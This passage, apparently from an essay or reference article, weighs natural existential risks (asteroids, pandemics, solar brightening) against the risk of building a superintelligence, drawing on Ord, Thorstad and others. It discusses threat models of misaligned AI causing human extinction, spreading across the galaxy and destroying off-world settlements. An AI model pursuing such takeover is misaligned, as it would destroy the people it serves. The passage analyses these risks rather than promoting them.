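A superintelligence could help most with objects that are too big, too small or found too late for these methods. An asteroid ten kilometres wide has about 240,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so a spacecraft like DART would hardly affect it. A comet from the outer Solar System may be visible for only a year or so before it arrives. Baum has proposed treating asteroids as small as 100 metres as potential causes of global catastrophe, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. NASA plans to find many of the rest with a space telescope, NEO Surveyor.

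By Ord's estimate, even a perfect defence against asteroids would reduce existential risk this century by only about 1 in a million. So a superintelligence that wanted to protect people should probably spend little of its first year on them.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural pandemics are harder to assess than asteroids, because nobody can observe the next one in advance and calculate its path. They can also be partly man-made, since farms bring animals and people into contact and aeroplanes carry infections between continents within a day. A disease that killed an isolated group of people 50,000 years ago might have left no trace, but the same disease could now reach every city. Baum therefore thinks that even a high chance of extinction from natural pandemics would be consistent with our long survival.

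ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. They note that infectious disease contributed to 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. They also cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Even after those losses, the survivors' descendants number in the millions.

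Baum is right that history doesn't rule out a disease that could cause human extinction, but that is no reason to expect one. We have much better evidence for frequent pandemics that fall far short of extinction. One estimate he cites is a 1.6 percent chance each year of a pandemic that kills at least a thousandth of the world's population, a threshold that COVID-19 probably passed.

An engineered pandemic might not have the same limits. A natural virus only has to infect enough people to keep spreading, and nothing in that process favours killing all of them. Someone designing a virus could try to combine slow symptoms, easy transmission and high lethality. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century at 1 in 30, over three hundred times his figure for natural ones. However, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and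 Higgins, called extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though they didn't rule it out.

If Ord is even roughly right, a superintelligence that set out to protect people from pandemics would mostly have to protect them from diseases that other people engineer. Vaccines and clean air would help against both natural and engineered diseases. To stop someone from building a virus, it might also have to monitor laboratories, DNA orders and perhaps people's homes. Many people who would gladly let a machine deflect asteroids would object to this monitoring. A superintelligence that cared about privacy as well as survival might deliberately leave some of the risk in place.

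AI might increase this risk before reducing it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a concern that AI could advance biology faster than governments learn to control the results. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, because immune systems might not recognise them. A capable but obedient AI could help someone make such bacteria years before anyone built a superintelligence that could deal with the harm.

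### How far ahead the agent plans

An agent that doesn't care about people would weigh a natural hazard by how likely it is to interrupt the agent's plans. If we assume for simplicity that the asteroid risk stays at Ord's figure of 1 in a million per century, the chance of a catastrophe over 1,000 years is about 1 in 100,000. Over a billion years, the agent should expect ten catastrophes, with only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none.

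Over a decade, the risk is only 1 in 10 million. An agent planning a billion years ahead also has to allow for a hazard that is close to certain. The Sun is gradually brightening, which will make the Earth uninhabitable for people in roughly a billion years and would eventually destroy any computers on the surface. Baum mentions blocking some of the sunlight or moving the Earth further out, although he suspects it may be easier to live elsewhere.

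Most agents would fall somewhere in between. Suppose an agent expects the same benefit *v* every year, discounts it at a rate *r*, and would lose all future benefits if a disaster with an annual chance *λ* occurred. Without the hazard its future is worth *v*/*r* today, and with the hazard it is worth *v*/(*r* + *λ*). The hazard therefore takes away this share of its value:

*λ*/(*r* + *λ*)

For asteroids, a risk of 1 in a million per century makes *λ* 1 in 100 million per year. An agent that discounts at 1 percent a year loses about a millionth of its future's value. If it discounts at 1 percent every 10,000 years, it loses about 1 percent, and if it doesn't discount at all, it will almost certainly lose everything eventually.

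The impatient agent has only a weak reason to act, but that may be enough. If it controlled the world economy, which produces about $110 trillion a year, it could justify spending a millionth of that, or about $110 million a year, on asteroid defence. That would pay for many telescopes but not for a ring of interceptors around the Solar System, which only an agent with a very long view would have reason to build.

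### The time of perils

The long term matters to people too. If humanity survived every danger of its own making and faced only natural risks, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century, it would last about a million years on average. If a superintelligence reduced the risk to 1 in 10 million a century, the average would rise to a billion years. Natural hazards are a small part of the danger now, but they could be most of it in a future that was otherwise safe.

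Whether such a future is likely is the subject of a dispute about the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a lasting low level. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows why so much depends on it. He starts with a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

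*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours, while at 0.1 percent it is worth almost a thousand. If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, we gain *f* × *v*, whatever the value of *r*. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one extra century, because the next century is just as dangerous.

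People who think risk is very high therefore can't use this model to show that preventing a catastrophe now has astronomical value. They can if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level, after which the future is worth *V*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

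The second term accounts for nearly all of the total when *V* is large and *N* is small. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century now and later falls to 1 in 10,000 a century, which makes the safe future worth almost 10,000 centuries. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. The same cut is worth about three centuries if the danger lasts twenty, and about a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty, because humanity would almost certainly die out before it reached safety.

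Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. For it to be true, the risk would have to fall soon and very far, across every danger at once. Getting rid of nuclear weapons wouldn't be enough if engineered diseases kept the total risk at 20 percent.

The most direct reply is that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals match what people want for themselves, could meet both conditions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that such a machine would by definition pose no existential risk and would be powerful enough to eliminate all the others. But that power doesn't follow from the definition, because a machine can be far more intelligent than people and still be unable to stop every virus designer without using methods people would reject. It would also have to prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence with worse goals, and keep its own goals intact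 for as long as the safe period is meant to last. If it managed all this, the time of perils could end within decades. Thorstad's formula can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because it takes the length of the dangerous period as given.

Space settlement could also reduce risk, but Thorstad doubts that it would reduce it enough. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that only a few settlements have to survive. Some groups would leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons and might choose to cut off contact. A dangerous AI can't spread by radio to people who refuse to listen, and an attacker would have little reason to travel so far to kill them.

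Settling other worlds works best against hazards that strike one world at a time. Suppose there are ten self-sufficient settlements, each with a 10 percent chance of surviving some dangerous era. If their chances are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one survives. If a single cause determines whether all ten survive, the chance stays at 10 percent. Asteroid impacts are close to independent, while a hostile superintelligence is much closer to a single shared cause. One commenter on the essay points out that an ordinary spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that an AI able to wipe out people on Earth could probably do the same to smaller, more fragile settlements.

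Another commenter notes that early settlements would depend on supplies from Earth. Until they could make their own medicines and machine parts, a disaster on Earth might destroy them too, though more slowly. Settlement could therefore make the distant future safer while doing little to reduce risk over the next century or two, the period that matters most in Thorstad's model.

### Natural risk and the risk of building the machine

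A superintelligence could protect people from asteroids only after they had taken the risk of building it. Ord estimates a 10 percent chance that AI whose goals conflict with ours will cause an existential catastrophe this century. That is 1,000 times his estimate for all natural causes combined and 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets.

Geologists can estimate natural risks by dating old craters and eruptions, but there are no past superintelligences to study, so estimates of AI risk depend on arguments and opinion. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or something equally bad. The respondents could all be wrong, but their estimates would have to be about a thousand times too high for natural hazards to be the larger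 risk.

State risks, such as asteroids, accumulate over time, whereas building a superintelligence is a "step risk", most of which comes at a single transition. Delaying it adds to the state risks but may reduce the step risk, if researchers use the time to learn how to control what they are building.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives rough estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would reduce this chance by about 1 percentage point. A year's delay would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural existential risk. On these figures, waiting fifty years would remove nearly all of the AI risk and expose humanity to a natural risk of about 1 in 20,000.

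The result would hold even if the guess about research were far too optimistic. Siding with Baum would not strengthen the case for hurrying much either. If natural risk were a hundred times Ord's estimate, or 1 percent a century, a year's delay would add 0.01 percentage points of risk, still a hundredth of the supposed gain from research. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore very poor reasons to hurry. According to the report, the strongest reason to build a superintelligence sooner is that it might help people survive other new technologies, especially engineered viruses.

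All these calculations leave out harm short of an existential catastrophe. About 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that a benevolent superintelligence might cure, and a natural pandemic could kill millions more while superintelligence is delayed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to favour developing it quickly. For them, ending ordinary illness could justify a risk that would be absurd to accept for protection from asteroids, though those already alive would benefit only if they survived the transition to superintelligence.

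### What comes after

Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might then spread to other stars and keep working for billions of years. Bostrom usually defines an existential catastrophe as either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. If the AI counts as intelligent life from Earth, replacing humanity wouldn't meet the first part of this definition. To know whether it met the second, we would have to decide how desirable the AI's future was.

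Some people think a superintelligence could be very desirable. Mindplex's *cosmists and terrans in space* predicts that as conscious AI spreads into the universe, people and machines will gradually stop seeing themselves as different. On this view, an asteroid would end human civilization, whereas an AI could continue it.

The AI could also destroy more than an asteroid would. After the impact that killed the dinosaurs, some of the surviving animals eventually evolved into humans. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, about fifteen times as long as that took, so a second intelligent species might evolve if an asteroid killed the first. That could not happen on a planet covered in an AI's factories. An expanding AI could also threaten other civilisations, if any exist within its reach, whereas an asteroid impact would harm only life on Earth.

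A superintelligence's spread through the universe could be good or bad. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is as serious and as likely a danger as extinction, and that a superintelligence could cause it or help prevent it. An asteroid that left Earth lifeless would be a better outcome than an indifferent AI filling a galaxy with minds that were miserable for as long as they were useful.

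Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the question of why extinction is bad "deceptively complex" and outlines the main positions. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of how people die would judge the asteroid and the AI by the deaths they caused, and would give the AI no credit for what it did afterwards. Someone who also mourns the loss of everything humanity might have achieved would ask whether the machines had achieved any of it. Neither would see any value in an AI turning a billion galaxies into paperclips, though it would have expanded as far as anyone predicted.
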